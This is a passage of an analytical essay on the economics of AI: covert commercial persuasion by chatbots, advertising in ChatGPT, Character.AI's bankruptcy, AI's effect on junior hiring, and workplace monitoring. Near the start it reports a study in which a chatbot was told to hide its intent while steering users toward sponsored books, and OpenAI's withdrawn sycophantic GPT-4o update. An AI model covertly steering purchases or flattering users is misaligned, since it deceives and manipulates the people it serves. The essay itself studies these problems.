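A chatbot that can keep users talking when they try to leave can probably also influence what they buy. In *Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations*, Salvi, Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro (2026) had 2,012 people choose an e-book to receive, using either a search engine or a chatbot. The researchers randomly designated a fifth of the books as sponsored, without telling participants. With the search engine, which placed sponsored books more prominently, 22.4 per cent of people chose one, hardly more than the 20 per cent expected by chance. When a chatbot tried to persuade people to choose a sponsored book, 61.2 per cent did.

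Most people didn't notice the persuasion, and a "Sponsored" label did not significantly reduce it. When the researchers told the chatbot to hide its intentions, fewer than a tenth of people detected them. Most of these people were naive users, in the terms of the advertising model by Acemoglu, Huttenlocher and colleagues. The harm was probably small, because the researchers chose the sponsored books at random, so these books should have been as good as the rest. But with a loan or a medical treatment, the seller willing to pay the most for the recommendation may have the worst offer.

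Users have some defence. *Just Ask for a Table* (2026) reports that a short request for a table defeats sponsored recommendations in 12 AI models. But users have to suspect that the chatbot is steering them before they think to ask for one, and most of Salvi and colleagues' participants suspected nothing.

### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

In late April 2025 OpenAI updated GPT-4o, then ChatGPT's default model, and withdrew the update within days because it was too sycophantic. In May, OpenAI wrote that it had added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. It believed that this and other changes had weakened the main reward, which had been limiting sycophancy. Some of its expert testers had felt the new version was slightly off, but users who tried it in advance seemed to like it, so OpenAI released it.

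This is the mechanism that Sharma and colleagues warn about, in a product with hundreds of millions of users. ChatGPT carried no advertising at the time, so ads can't have been the cause. OpenAI reversed the change after a public backlash, which shows that companies also have a reason to avoid flattery that people can see. A mistake in combining several rewards explains the episode at least as well as a plan to hold users' attention.

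Milder sycophancy may never provoke a backlash. Cheng and colleagues tested eleven models, including a version of GPT-4o from before the update. As a group, the models endorsed users far more often than people did.

### ChatGPT with ads and Claude without

OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, once called advertising a "last resort", according to The Business Index's *Sam Altman Called Ads A Last Resort Now They're Worth $1 Billion* (2026). OpenAI began testing ads in ChatGPT in the United States in February 2026. OpenAI's *A milestone in expanding access to AI* (2026) reports that the ads were earning money at a rate of $1 billion a year by the end of August, and presents them as a way to keep a free version available to more than a billion weekly users. The number of advertisers rose from 20,000 in late August to more than 100,000 in October, according to The Information's *OpenAI Expands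 ChatGPT Ads to 26 More Countries*.

OpenAI promises to label ads, keep them separate from ChatGPT's answers and not let them influence those answers. *OpenAI Launches Visual Ads in ChatGPT* (2026) reports that the company also aims to keep ads out of conversations where the user is emotionally vulnerable. *OpenAI Details How ChatGPT's LLM Ad Stack Selects And Serves Ads* (Osmundson, 2026) describes how OpenAI uses a language model to work out what a user wants from several messages, then runs an auction for the ad space. What people tell the chatbot can therefore determine which ads they see, even though advertisers can't read their private chats.

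If OpenAI keeps these promises, ChatGPT's answers won't contain the kind of persuasion that Salvi and colleagues tested. Longer conversations offer more places for ads, and the promises deal less directly with this incentive to keep people talking. *ChatGPT is adding new ads* (Schoon, 2026) reports a test of ads that appear while ChatGPT is processing a request.

Ads bring in $1 billion a year, or about $1 for each weekly user. If OpenAI changed its answers to suit advertisers now, it would risk a lot of trust for little money, but that could change as ad revenue grows. According to MediaPost's *ChatGPT Ads Reaches $1B* (2026), advertising agencies complained just before the August announcement that they weren't seeing results, which gives OpenAI a reason to make its ads more effective. *ChatGPT 广告年化收入运行率已达 10 亿美元* (杨, 2026), on the Chinese news site DoNews, adds that OpenAI is under pressure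 to justify its $852 billion valuation before it goes public.

In Pettit's view, merely having the power to steer people's purchases unnoticed could amount to domination. A promise that users can't verify gives them very little control over that power. They would have more control if outside auditors could compare answers with and without advertisers.

Anthropic has committed to keeping Claude free of advertising, and DoNews reports that the company mocked OpenAI's ads in its first Super Bowl campaign. This shows that a developer can hope to win customers by promising not to show them ads. The promise may have cost Anthropic little, since it earns its money from subscriptions and business customers. Anthropic could also reverse it later, just as OpenAI began showing ads after being reluctant to do so.

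Avoiding ads removes a developer's motive to favour an advertiser's product, but not its motive to please users. Subscribers who enjoy being agreed with are more likely to renew, and a developer funded by subscriptions still learns from ratings. Claude has no ads, yet Sharma and colleagues found all their cases of disempowerment potential in its conversations.

### Character.AI

Character.AI let people create chatbot characters and talk to those made by others. At the time of De Freitas and colleagues' study, it sold extras, so its revenue depended on people returning to their characters. CBS News' *Character.ai files for bankruptcy, citing legal and operational woes* reports that several families sued the company, claiming that their teenage children had died by suicide or harmed themselves after using its chatbots. In late 2025 the company announced that it would bar under-18s from open-ended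 chats with its characters.

Character.AI filed for bankruptcy on 12 October 2026. In *An Update on Character.ai* (2026), the company blames "significant legal, regulatory, and operational headwinds". A court filing quoted in Bot Mutiny's *Character.AI Files for Chapter 11 in Delaware* (2026) lists high costs first, "coupled with potential litigation related liabilities and regulatory engagement". Law360's *Character.AI Files Ch. 11 With $20M Sale Bid From Disney* reports debts of more than $50 million and also stresses development costs.

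Lawsuits probably contributed to the bankruptcy, but the company might have failed without them, so its failure doesn't prove that the law eventually punishes products that exploit attention. A chatbot that people use for hours is expensive to run and loses money unless they pay for it or see enough ads. The limits on teenagers may also have driven users away, in which case safety measures hurt the business as well as lawsuits. The families' claims concern harm that had already happened, and a company with large debts may have little left to pay them.

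According to Law360, when Character.AI filed, it planned to auction its assets, starting from a $20 million bid by Disney that would have covered less than half of the company's debts. The company hoped a buyer would keep the platform running and said it would otherwise wind it down.

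## Records of AI use, hiring and monitoring at work

People can delete a consumer chatbot, but employees usually have to use the AI their employer buys, and the employer decides what to do with the time it saves. Anthropic has published some of the most detailed records of how employers use AI. The company also sells AI to employers, so its findings are more convincing where hiring data from other organisations support them.

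### How Anthropic classifies conversations

Since early 2025 Anthropic has published the Anthropic Economic Index, a series of reports on how people use Claude. Software matches each conversation in an anonymised sample to a work task and classifies how the person and Claude shared the work. Anthropic counts a conversation as augmentation if the user learns something, works on the task with Claude in several rounds or gets feedback. It counts a conversation as automation if the user hands over the whole task, or does little more than paste error messages back until the result works. For example, a manager who asks for a sales report and takes the finished document has automated the task, while one who writes the report and asks Claude to find its weak points has used augmentation.

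On Claude.ai, where people type to the chatbot themselves, 52 per cent of conversations counted as augmentation in November 2025 and 53 per cent in February 2026, according to the marketing news site PPC Land. Businesses that connect their own software to Claude through the API mostly automate. In its September 2025 report, Anthropic classified 77 per cent of their uses as automation, compared with about 50 per cent of use on Claude.ai.

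For February 2026, Anthropic (2026) reports slightly more augmentation on the API as well. PPC Land reports that automation there fell sharply, but attributes this to a change in how the index classifies workflows. The fall is therefore weak evidence that businesses gave people a larger part in the work. The same article describes API uses with little human involvement, such as software that monitors market positions and proposes trades.

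In January 2026 Anthropic (2026) added other measures, including how much autonomy users give Claude on a scale from 1 to 5. It later used this measure to compare its chat and office products with Claude Code, a tool that can work through a long job by itself. The median blog post took 13 rounds of conversation in the chat and office products but one prompt in Claude Code. Claude had 0.37 points more autonomy in Claude Code on average, and about two-thirds of this difference came from people delegating more of the same tasks. A gap of 0.26 points remained when both products used Anthropic's Sonnet models. How a developer packages a model therefore seems to affect how much people delegate, although people may also choose Claude Code because they want to delegate.

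### Automated conversations and lost jobs

An automated conversation doesn't necessarily replace a worker. Coach, the imaginary product that suggests replies to a furniture shop's support staff, sends each customer's message to an AI through the API and gets back a complete answer. The record of that exchange looks like automation because it doesn't show the employee who then reads the answer, changes it and decides whether to send it.

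Augmentation can also eliminate jobs. If Claude helps an insurer's clerks process claims faster, the insurer needs fewer clerks unless it gets more claims. The index would still count those conversations as augmentation. Conversations also vary greatly in size, from fixing a comma to building an app, so the 77 per cent figure for API uses does not measure a share of working hours.

Even so, the label may help predict which occupations lose jobs. *Canaries in the Coal Mine?* (Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen, 2025) found that employment of young workers fell in occupations where people mostly used Claude for automation, but not where they mostly used it for augmentation.

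Anthropic linked about 9,700 users' survey answers to records of how they used Claude. Those who delegated most expected AI to take over more of their tasks within a year, yet they were the most optimistic about their pay, job security and the meaning of their work. About 30 per cent of respondents worked in computing or mathematics, compared with 4 per cent of US workers, and another 23 per cent were managers. People who direct the AI and get credit for its output have good reason to be optimistic, but a survey of users leaves out the applicants they no longer need to hire. Among respondents, early-career workers said AI could do the largest share of their work, and they worried most about losing their jobs.

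Employers could automate much more than they do. Anthropic cites an estimate that language models could in theory help with 94 per cent of tasks in computing and mathematics and 90 per cent in office administration, but people use Claude for only a fraction of what is feasible.

### Less hiring at 58 companies

Anthropic's *Working with AI* (2026) examines what employers do with the results, drawing on 66 interviews at 58 US companies that use Claude. The companies include law firms, trucking companies, century-old manufacturers and AI start-ups.

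*AI's job impact is showing up in the hiring plan* (Neely, 2026) reports that two-thirds of the companies it covers said they were hiring less because of AI. Only two described eliminating a job that someone held. Most of the reduction came from companies that expected to grow without adding the staff they would otherwise have needed, and about a third came from companies not replacing people who resigned. One company cut the number of reviewers it planned to hire by more than 90 per cent after an AI agent began checking documents against its approval rules. Ten companies hired more people because of AI, mainly to introduce the tools.

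A company that hires fewer people instead of laying off staff avoids severance pay, bad publicity and conflict with its workers. The applicants it would have hired usually don't know who they are, so they can't object. This gives employers a reason to use AI in place of new hires before replacing current workers, even when AI could do both groups' work equally well.

Some people outside these companies probably lost work. *A社曝光了一份AI整顿职场魔幻实录，请甩给你那位沉迷AI提效的老板* (2026), on the Chinese site Huxiu, reports that nine companies had cut outsourcing in areas such as software development, customer service and legal work. *AI Isn't Firing People Yet* (Faisal, 2026) reports that contractors abroad were particularly affected. If a US company cancels a contract and the contractor in Colombia dismisses ten people, the US company can still truthfully report no layoffs.

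The companies valued AI mostly for increasing output. Huxiu reports that, among uses with a clear benefit, 55 per cent raised the company's output, 19 per cent cut its costs and 7 per cent directly benefited employees. Only 1 per cent gave employees more rest. The 7 per cent excludes indirect gains to employees, such as bonuses, but it suggests that employers rarely adopt AI to make their employees' lives easier.

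Some employees respond by hiding the time they save. One executive found that staff wouldn't say how much time AI saved them because they wanted to spend those ten hours a week walking their dogs. These employees resemble the analyst in Wu and Sundararajan's model who would rather not train an AI twin. Their secrecy also hurts the company, because workers who hide a useful shortcut can't teach it to anyone else.

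Employers also made different choices about training. One company decided that it could do without junior analysts because executives could now query its databases themselves with AI. Neely objects that juniors learn what to question in the results by writing and defending those queries. Huxiu reports that law firms, by contrast, had junior lawyers review AI drafts with senior ones to develop the juniors' judgement. Such training uses resources now to build skills the firms will need later, and in Caosun and Aral's model, a manager who expects to leave soon has less reason to provide it.

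According to Faisal, the most valuable uses of AI involved reorganising work, for example by giving one person responsibility for a whole process. That could empower the person or leave them doing three people's jobs for one salary. Faisal also notes that Anthropic chose the companies for variety, so the shares don't describe US employers in general. The companies were talking to their own supplier, and a manager may prefer to credit AI for a hiring cut that had more to do with weak sales.

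### Junior staff at Anthropic

*How employment is changing at Anthropic* (Wilmers, Catipon and colleagues, 2026) found that Anthropic, too, was hiring a smaller share of juniors for technical jobs. Juniors' share of new technical hires fell from 27 to 9 per cent, according to Token Runner's *The Missing Junior* (2026), which quotes the study at length. Their share of all technical staff fell from 21 per cent in early 2025 to 14 per cent in mid-2026. In the company's April 2026 survey, roughly one in three managers in machine learning, and one in five in software, said AI had led them to cut back on hiring.

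These shares come from a company that tripled in size within a year, while technical staff fell from 61 to 56 per cent of its workforce. Suppose it grew from 1,000 people to 3,000. The number of junior technical staff would have risen by more than 80 per cent, from about 128 (1,000 × 0.61 × 0.21) to about 235 (3,000 × 0.56 × 0.14), even though their share of technical staff fell by a third. At a company that wasn't growing, the same fall would have meant fewer junior jobs.

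Wilmers and colleagues also calculate that by August 2026 Anthropic's AI agents were working six hours for every hour its employees worked. This ratio doesn't measure the agents' share of the work, because one person can run several agents at once and an hour of an agent's time may produce less than an hour of a person's. The study offers better evidence that AI raised output: it followed the same employees over time and found that they produced more as they adopted new tools. But employees chose when to adopt them, and Wilmers and colleagues caution that more code isn't necessarily better code.

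Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Says AI Agents Cut Its Entry-Level Hiring* (2026) reports that outside researchers quoted by the Guardian questioned the motives behind the study because Anthropic was expected to list its shares as soon as November. Axios' *Anthropic study says job impact is more evolution than apocalypse* (2026) had similarly noted in January that the company gains users and investors by portraying its technology as revolutionary. Anthropic's interests could bias its research in either direction, since a report that AI agents do junior engineers' work is good advertising for the agents, and a report that customers have laid off few people reassures those customers and lawmakers.

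The study includes an admission that is hard to read as advertising. Anthropic gives its staff shares, tracks which jobs are at risk and tries to move people into new roles, but it concedes that none of this directly addresses the slowdown in junior hiring, because protecting current employees "will not benefit those not hired to begin with".

### Young workers in exposed jobs

Independent research finds a similar pattern among young workers in the United States and France. By August 2026, Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen had found in *No Widespread Displacement, but the AI Employment Gap for Young...* (2026) that employment of 22- to 25-year-olds in the jobs most exposed to AI was 19 per cent below that of their peers. Neely notes that most of the gap comes from weaker hiring, and that the researchers leave open how much of it AI caused.

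In *Generative AI: the first changes in the labour market are affecting young people* (2026), France's central bank, the Banque de France, found that permanent hiring of young people had fallen more in occupations exposed to AI since late 2022, but it found no discernible fall in total headcount. Statistics Canada, however, found no broad evidence that AI had substantially reduced hiring in its own data, Head Topics reported in *StatCan study finds little evidence AI is driving youth hiring decline* (2026). Hiring of young people in Canada had also fallen in jobs with little exposure to AI.

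Anthropic's research on the whole US labour market shows a smaller effect of AI than its studies of companies might suggest. A study it published in March 2026 found "no systematic increase in unemployment for highly exposed workers" (quoted in Rediff's *Anthropic Study*, 2026). But it found that young people were about half a percentage point less likely to start a job in an exposed occupation. This is a fall of 14 per cent, which implies a drop from about 3.6 young people in a hundred to 3.1. According to State of AI, the study describes this result as "barely statistically significant" and finds no similar effect for workers over 25. In July, Anthropic's economist Peter McCrory still saw no significant effect of AI on the US labour market (Fortune, 2026).

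Both findings can be right. New entrants to a few occupations make up a small part of the workforce, and someone who can't find work as a programmer may stay at university or take a job in a shop, neither of which would raise unemployment among programmers.

### AI or the business cycle

Employers hired fewer juniors for other reasons too. Entry-level hiring at 12 large technology companies was about 65 per cent lower than in 2019, according to figures from the investment firm SignalFire reported in Startup Fortune's *Big Tech Quietly Stopped Hiring Junior Coders, and the Data Proves It* (2026). An earlier Dataconomy account of SignalFire's research says that the end of low interest rates was a major cause, because companies had hired too many people between 2020 and 2022. A company that still has too many engineers may hire unusually few for several years, so hiring could fall this far below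 its 2019 level without AI being the cause.

Comparing occupations and age groups removes some of these other causes. The figures in this example are invented.

| Change in employment | Occupations exposed to AI | Other occupations | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Workers aged 22 to 25 | −15% | −6% | 9 points |
| Workers aged 35 to 45 | −3% | −1% | 2 points |

A general slump would hurt young people in both kinds of occupation, so it can't easily explain the nine-point gap in the first row. Higher interest rates might hurt exposed occupations more, because many of those jobs are in technology companies, but they should hurt older workers in those occupations too. Subtracting the two-point gap among older workers leaves seven points that might be due to AI.

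This still isn't proof, because a company that stops hiring for any reason mostly shuts out the young. High interest rates could therefore produce the same seven points without any AI. To rule this out, researchers could compare jobs exposed and unexposed to AI within the same company, since it faces the same interest rates when hiring for either. *Canaries in the Coal Mine?* made this kind of comparison and still found a gap. Researchers could get even stronger evidence by comparing similar companies that adopted AI at different times and checking whether each company's hiring fell only after it adopted AI.

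A general recession is unlikely to explain the decline in the US, where unemployment was only 4.2 per cent in June 2026 and there were roughly as many vacancies as unemployed people. A slump confined to technology companies is still possible. In Canada, Statistics Canada's finding suggests that a weak market for all young workers explains at least part of the decline, though AI could have added to it in some occupations.

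The evidence that AI has affected young people's hiring in the United States is therefore fairly good, but nobody has measured the size of the effect well. There is much less evidence that AI has put large numbers of experienced workers out of work.

### Software that manages people

Weaker hiring also leaves people who have jobs more exposed to domination, in Lovett's terms, because they have fewer other jobs to move to. Software can further increase an employer's power by doing part of a manager's job, such as assigning tasks, setting the pace of work, rating performance or deciding who gets a warning.

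Automated management usually starts with records that the work produces, such as parcel scans, a van's location, keystrokes or recorded calls. Software compares these with a target, which may depend on how fast colleagues work. It then alerts a manager or acts by itself, for instance by sending the worker fewer orders. The worker may see only the result and have no way to find out which record caused it.

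AI makes it much cheaper to check what people say and write. Suppose the furniture shop's staff answer 10,000 customer queries a month and a supervisor needs three minutes to review each answer. Reviewing them all would take 500 hours, so the supervisor reviews only a few hundred. If an AI can review an answer for two cents, the shop can check all 10,000 for $200 a month.

AI tools that employers buy for other purposes can produce the same information. According to Huxiu, some managers in the *Working with AI* interviews used AI-generated reports on workloads and error rates to question staff about drops in efficiency as they happened. Wilmers and colleagues used summaries of Anthropic employees' chats to estimate how much time the employees spent managing AI agents. They did not name any employees, but an employer could use similar records to assess individuals.

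Automated management is already common. *Algorithmic management in the workplace*, an OECD study by Milanez, Lemmens and Ruggiu (2025), surveyed managers at more than 6,000 companies in six countries. About 90 per cent of the US companies used at least one tool to instruct, monitor or evaluate workers, compared with an average of 79 per cent in the four European countries and 40 per cent in Japan. These figures include ordinary scheduling software with no AI, so they don't measure how many people work under coercive surveillance.

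The OECD also surveyed managers. They often said that the tools improved their decisions, but 28 per cent were concerned that it was unclear who was accountable for a wrong decision, and 27 per cent said they couldn't easily follow the software's logic. Workers will struggle to contest a decision that their manager can't explain.

### Health and autonomy under monitoring

Monitoring seems to harm workers slightly on average without making them more productive. *A meta-analysis of the effects of electronic performance monitoring on work outcomes* (Ravid, White and colleagues, 2023) combined 94 samples totalling more than 23,000 people. Monitoring had almost no correlation with performance (−0.01). Its correlation with stress was 0.11, which means it accounted for only about 1 per cent of the differences in stress between people. Much of this research predates current AI, and an average can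 hide a few workplaces where monitoring is brutal.

Monitoring may cause stress partly by reducing workers' autonomy. *Private Eyes, They See Your Every Move* (Glavin, Bierman and Schieman, 2024) surveyed 3,508 Canadian workers. Those who felt more closely watched reported less autonomy, more pressure and more violations of their privacy. These were in turn associated with more distress and lower job satisfaction. But employers may monitor stressful jobs more closely, so the survey can't establish that monitoring caused the distress.

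The physical risks of monitoring depend on how the employer uses the data. *The "Injury-Productivity Trade-off"* (2024), a US Senate committee's report on Amazon, found that the company's warehouses recorded over 30 per cent more injuries than the industry average in 2023. It also described an internal Amazon study that linked faster work to more injuries, and said the company had rejected changes that might have slowed the work. Amazon disputed the report and called the internal analysis flawed. An employer could also use the scanners that measure a worker's speed to prompt breaks, but it pays for a break immediately and may bear only part of the cost of an injury.

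### Why cheap monitoring can lower pay

Even if monitoring doesn't raise performance on average, employers may want it because it lets them get the same performance for less pay. *Equilibrium Unemployment as a Worker Discipline Device* (Shapiro and Stiglitz, 1984) explains the mechanism. An employer who can't easily see whether people work hard can pay them more than they would earn elsewhere, so that they have something to lose if they are caught slacking.

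In a simplified version, a worker saves e dollars' worth of effort a month by slacking. The employer catches a slacker in any month with probability q and dismisses them. A dismissed worker loses the monthly rent R for the T months it takes to find an equally good job. Slacking doesn't pay if:

qRT ≥ e, so the smallest rent that works is R = e/(qT)

Suppose e is $200, q is 5 per cent and T is 20 months. The employer must pay a rent of 200/(0.05 × 20) = $200 a month. If software raises q to 50 per cent, a rent of $20 is enough. If the software costs $30 a month per worker, the employer saves $150 and the worker loses $180. The worker works exactly as hard as before, so the two together are worse off by the $30 spent on software. As in the waiter example, the employer profits by taking over a rent while total income falls.

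Slower hiring, like more monitoring, reduces what an employer has to pay for hard work. If finding an equally good job takes 40 months instead of 20, the employer without software can cut the rent from $200 to $100.

This only works if the software is accurate. If it also gets a share f of hard-working people dismissed each month, working hard offers less protection, and the rent rises to e/((q − f)T). If the software catches 15 per cent of slackers but wrongly flags 10 per cent of diligent workers, the employer has to pay a rent of 200/(0.05 × 20) = $200, the same as before, and also loses good staff.

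There is less evidence than theory on pay, and much of it concerns human supervisors. Groshen and Krueger (1990), in *The Structure of Supervision and Pay in Hospitals*, found that staff nurses tended to earn less where there was more supervision, but found no clear pattern in the other hospital jobs they studied. Employers also pay well to attract and keep skilled people, and monitoring doesn't remove those reasons. Monitoring may even raise pay if workers dislike it and can easily find jobs without it. Call-centre staff and warehouse workers are in a weaker position, because software can measure much of what they do and employers can replace them quickly.

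## Surveys of what workers want, compared with what investors fund

Employers choose most of the AI that people use at work, so records of use and hiring reflect employers' preferences more than workers'. To learn what workers would choose, *Future of Work with AI Agents* (Shao, Zope et al., 2025) surveyed 1,500 of them in 104 US occupations. They rated 844 tasks that can be done on a computer, taken from a government database of job tasks.

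### What 1,500 workers would hand over

Workers first imagined an AI that could do the task completely and rated how worried they would be about losing their job. They also rated how much they enjoyed the task, leaving pay aside. They then answered the main question, "how much do you want an AI to do it for you?", on a scale from 1 (not at all) to 5 (entirely).

The average answer was above 3 for 46.1 per cent of tasks. Tax preparers gave 5.00 to scheduling appointments with clients, while graphic designers gave 1.78 to creating designs and sample layouts. The most common reason for wanting automation was to free time for more valuable work, which workers chose in 69 per cent of the answers of 3 or higher.

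Both that reason and the phrase "for you" assume that the worker keeps the job. Payroll clerks gave a rating of 4.60 to recording corrections to people's pay. A clerk can want to hand that task over and still object if the employer automates enough such tasks to dismiss half the payroll office. The 46.1 per cent therefore measures how often workers would like to be rid of a task, not how often they would welcome their employer automating it.

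Workers also used the Human Agency Scale to rate how much of their own involvement each task would need if an AI assisted with it.

| Level | How the person and the AI share the task |
|---|---|
| H1 | The AI does it alone |
| H2 | The AI needs a little human input to do its best |
| H3 | They are equal partners and do better together than either would alone |
| H4 | The AI needs human input to finish successfully |
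| H5 | The AI can't function without continuous human involvement |

H3 was the most common level in 47 of the 104 occupations (45.2 per cent). Shao and colleagues call this the level that workers desire, but workers were judging how much collaboration the task would need. A worker might think an AI needs constant supervision and not want to supervise it. H3 is also the middle of the scale, which people often choose when they are unsure.

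Fifty-two AI researchers and engineers rated the same tasks. Workers chose a higher level of human involvement than these experts for 47.5 per cent of tasks, the same level for 26.9 per cent and a lower one for the rest. According to the project's website, Stanford SALT Lab's *Future of Work with AI Agents*, workers chose a level two steps higher for 16.4 per cent of tasks. For example, financial examiners most often chose H4 for their work, while the experts most often chose H1. The experts may have missed what makes the job hard, but the examiners also had a reason to say that the job needs them.

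The score for any single task is unreliable. After adjusting for workers' backgrounds and attitudes, Shao and colleagues found that differences between tasks explained only about 5 per cent of the variation in how much people wanted automation. They collected at most about eight ratings per task, and even with eight, roughly 70 per cent of the remaining variation between task averages would reflect which workers happened to answer. They got similar results when they repeated the analysis on 238 tasks with clearer ratings, but they had chosen those tasks partly because their averages were extreme. Totals across hundreds of tasks are more reliable than a single task's score, such as the designers' 1.78.

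The lab's project news, which runs to May 2026, mentions no second wave of the survey. *Will AI Agents Free Us From Meaningless Work?* (Ghia, Ranjit and colleagues, 2026) comes closest to a replication. It asked 202 US workers the same two questions about 171 tasks, and also how pointless each task felt, for instance whether anything important would change if the worker stopped doing it. When a task's pointlessness score was one standard deviation higher, workers' desire to hand it over was 0.39 points higher on the five-point scale, and they thought the AI would need less of their help.

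### Hopes and fears in wider surveys

People who don't already use AI are less welcoming of it. Anthropic (2026) had the polling company YouGov survey 51,993 Americans aged 16 and over in November and December 2025. For most of 14 kinds of work task, a majority wanted no AI involvement in their own job. Even for research and data analysis, where they rated AI most capable, nearly half wanted none. Shao and colleagues' participants all did computer work and were imagining an AI that could do the whole task, which probably explains much of the difference.

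In the YouGov survey, 64 per cent were at least "somewhat worried" about AI taking jobs and 56 per cent about people becoming unable to think for themselves. Job loss worried 54 per cent of those who used AI at work every day and 70 per cent of those who didn't use AI at all. Only 15 per cent trusted AI companies to decide how people develop and use the technology. That result is fairly credible because it was awkward for the AI company that published it.

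Anthropic's users are more hopeful, but they are an unusual group. Only 12 per cent of the roughly 9,700 people in the survey Anthropic launched in April 2026 were women. When asked what they hoped an economy with AI would look like in ten years, more than half of respondents described working with AI in jobs that still felt meaningful, just over half wanted AI to take over the tedious parts of work, and about a third hoped that everyone would share the gains. Only 10 per cent thought they were likely to lose their own job within a year, but more than a third put a junior colleague's chance of losing theirs above 60 per cent.

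A version of Claude interviewed 80,508 users in 159 countries in December 2025 for Anthropic's *What 81,000 people want from AI*, and Claude then sorted their answers. The largest group, 19 per cent, wanted AI to handle routine work so that they could do their jobs better. Another 11 per cent mainly wanted time for family, friends and rest. Employers rarely share this second aim, judging by Anthropic's interviews with companies that use Claude.

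*What to Delegate, What to Preserve* (Wheeler, Rammouz and colleagues, 2026) asked 289 US adults who had used AI about 45 tasks from work and daily life. In their written answers, many were happy for an AI to do most of a task as long as they could oversee it or make the final decision. Respondents were more willing to delegate travel and communication than health or professional work, and less willing to delegate tasks when they thought automation would make life less fulfilling.

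Companies' inventions may not match these wishes. *Are We Automating the Joy Out of Work?* (Ranjit, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) used AI patents to estimate which of the 171 tasks AI was most likely to affect. Workers associated those tasks more with creativity, happiness and freedom than they did the others. The researchers also asked 197 software and AI engineers what kind of system they would design for each task. The engineers favoured AI that was polite, strict and imaginative, while workers wanted it to be straightforward, tolerant and practical.

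### Y Combinator and the four zones

Shao and colleagues tested whether investors back what workers want. They sorted the tasks into four zones by how much workers wanted each one automated and how the experts rated AI's ability to do it.

| Zone | Workers' desire | AI's capability | Share of tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Automation "Green Light" | High | High | 43.1% |
| Automation "Red Light" | Low | High | 31.6% |
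| R&D Opportunity | High | Low | 12.7% |
| Low Priority | Low | Low | 12.6% |

The graphic designers have little desire for AI to produce their layouts. If the experts rated AI's ability to do so at 2 out of 5, the task would be in the Low Priority Zone, and at 4 it would be in the Red Light Zone. Improvements in AI can therefore move a task into the Red Light Zone even if what designers want stays the same.

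The researchers then took 1,723 AI companies backed by Y Combinator, a well-known investor in very young companies, and had a language model match them to tasks. Of the matches, 41.0 per cent fell in the two low-desire zones, which the researchers call a critical mismatch. But those zones contain 44.2 per cent of the tasks, so picking tasks at random would have put slightly more matches there. Shao and colleagues also report no significant difference between zones in the average number of companies per task. Y Combinator's investments therefore appear unrelated to workers' wishes.

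The matching is also a poor measure of replacement. The language model matched a company to a task only if the people who do that task were among the product's main or intended users. A layout tool for graphic designers would count, but software that lets a shop owner do without a designer might not, because its user is the shop owner. Many of the matched companies presumably sell tools that help workers, so Y Combinator funds augmentation too. The count also gives a company that raised $500,000 the same weight as one that raised $500 million.

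One would expect this indifference to workers' preferences when employers are the customers. An employer will pay for software that does a task well even if workers don't want that task automated, and the designers' score of 1.78 affects the employer's decision only if the designers might quit or refuse to cooperate.

Workers' low desire to automate a task also doesn't prove that automating it would be bad for society. Ticket agents rated their desire to automate tracing lost baggage at 1.50, one of the two lowest scores in the survey, but their passengers might want it automated. Court clerks, by contrast, gave 4.33 to telling people when to appear in court, but if the AI gets the date wrong, someone else misses the hearing.

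The capability ratings have also become outdated since early 2025. The Remote Labor Index measures how often AI completes freelance projects, such as architectural drawings and videos, well enough for a paying client to accept. The Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* reports that the best result rose from 2.5 per cent at the index's launch to 15.8 per cent with Claude Fable 5. A quarter of Shao and colleagues' tasks were in the two low-capability zones, and that share has probably shrunk.

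AI still struggles with much of the work that people want to give it. For *JobBench*, Li, Feng and colleagues (2026) built 130 tests from duties that workers surveyed by Shao and colleagues wanted to delegate, such as a reporter's checking of facts against several sources. The best AI they tried scored 45.9 per cent on the harder half. They offer the tests as an alternative to those that select tasks by economic value, and hope developers will aim for what workers want. But they ranked the eligible occupations by total wages before choosing 35, so a task that workers hate in a small, badly paid occupation had little chance of being included.

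### Investors who count wages as their market

Fenwick's *AI as the Center of Gravity for VC* (2026) reports that AI companies received a record 61 per cent of venture capital funding in the first quarter of 2026. It is hard to say how much of this pays for products that replace workers. In February 2026 start-ups raised $189 billion, and Conffab's *Do AI-enabled companies need fewer people?* reports that 83 per cent of it went to OpenAI, Anthropic and the driverless-taxi company Waymo. Waymo automates driving, but employers can use OpenAI's and Anthropic's models either to help workers or to replace them. Any estimate of the share of investment that goes towards replacing workers would therefore depend mostly on how one counted those two companies.

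Some venture investors describe AI products explicitly as replacements for workers. *The $4.6T Services-as-Software opportunity*, by the venture firm Foundation Capital, describes thousands of start-ups "each pitching an intelligent agent to replace human workers", including AI accountants and AI paralegals. *Services*, an essay by the venture firm Sequoia, says companies spend six dollars on services for every dollar they spend on software. It distinguishes copilots, which help a worker, from autopilots, which do the whole job, and defines the market for autopilots as "all labour spend in a category". At that ratio, a seller of autopilots that captured a fifth of the spending on services would earn $1.20 for every dollar companies now spend on software.

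TBPN Digest's *Sequoia's Julien Bek* (2026), a summary of the essay, gives the example of Sierra, a customer-support company in Sequoia's portfolio that charges for each query it resolves. The newsletter writer Linas says Y Combinator and the venture firms Andreessen Horowitz and Bessemer have much the same plan. AI News quotes a less certain investor, Eric Bahn of Hustle Fund, who expected AI to automate more roles in 2026 but didn't know whether the result would be layoffs or more productive workers.

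Sequoia advises start-ups to begin with work that companies already outsource, because those companies have accepted that outsiders can do it. This fits the evidence that employers using Claude cut contractors before their own staff. The essay also predicts that copilots will turn into autopilots as they collect data on what good judgement looks like. If so, an investor who backs a tool for workers may be funding the collection of data that is later used to replace them, as Wu and Sundararajan's analyst feared.

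However, total wages are a poor estimate of what these products could earn. The furniture shop in the earlier example paid only a sixth as much for Resolver as it saved in wages, and competition between developers would lower the price further.

A few companies openly aim to replace all workers. In April 2025, Epoch AI co-founder Tamay Besiroglu announced a start-up called Mechanize to enable "the full automation of all work", according to Lokmat Times' *‘Mechanize’ claims ‘full automation’ of economy as AI threatens millions of jobs* (2025). Fortune reported that the head of PauseAI US, which campaigns against advanced AI, called Besiroglu a traitor. Mechanize's business is much narrower so far. Distill Intelligence's *Latest Mechanize News & Updates* describes a company of 30 to 50 people that builds simulated workplaces for training AI coding agents. It raised $9.1 million in April 2026,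 about 0.005 per cent of what start-ups had raised in February.

### Whether data centres need the money from wages

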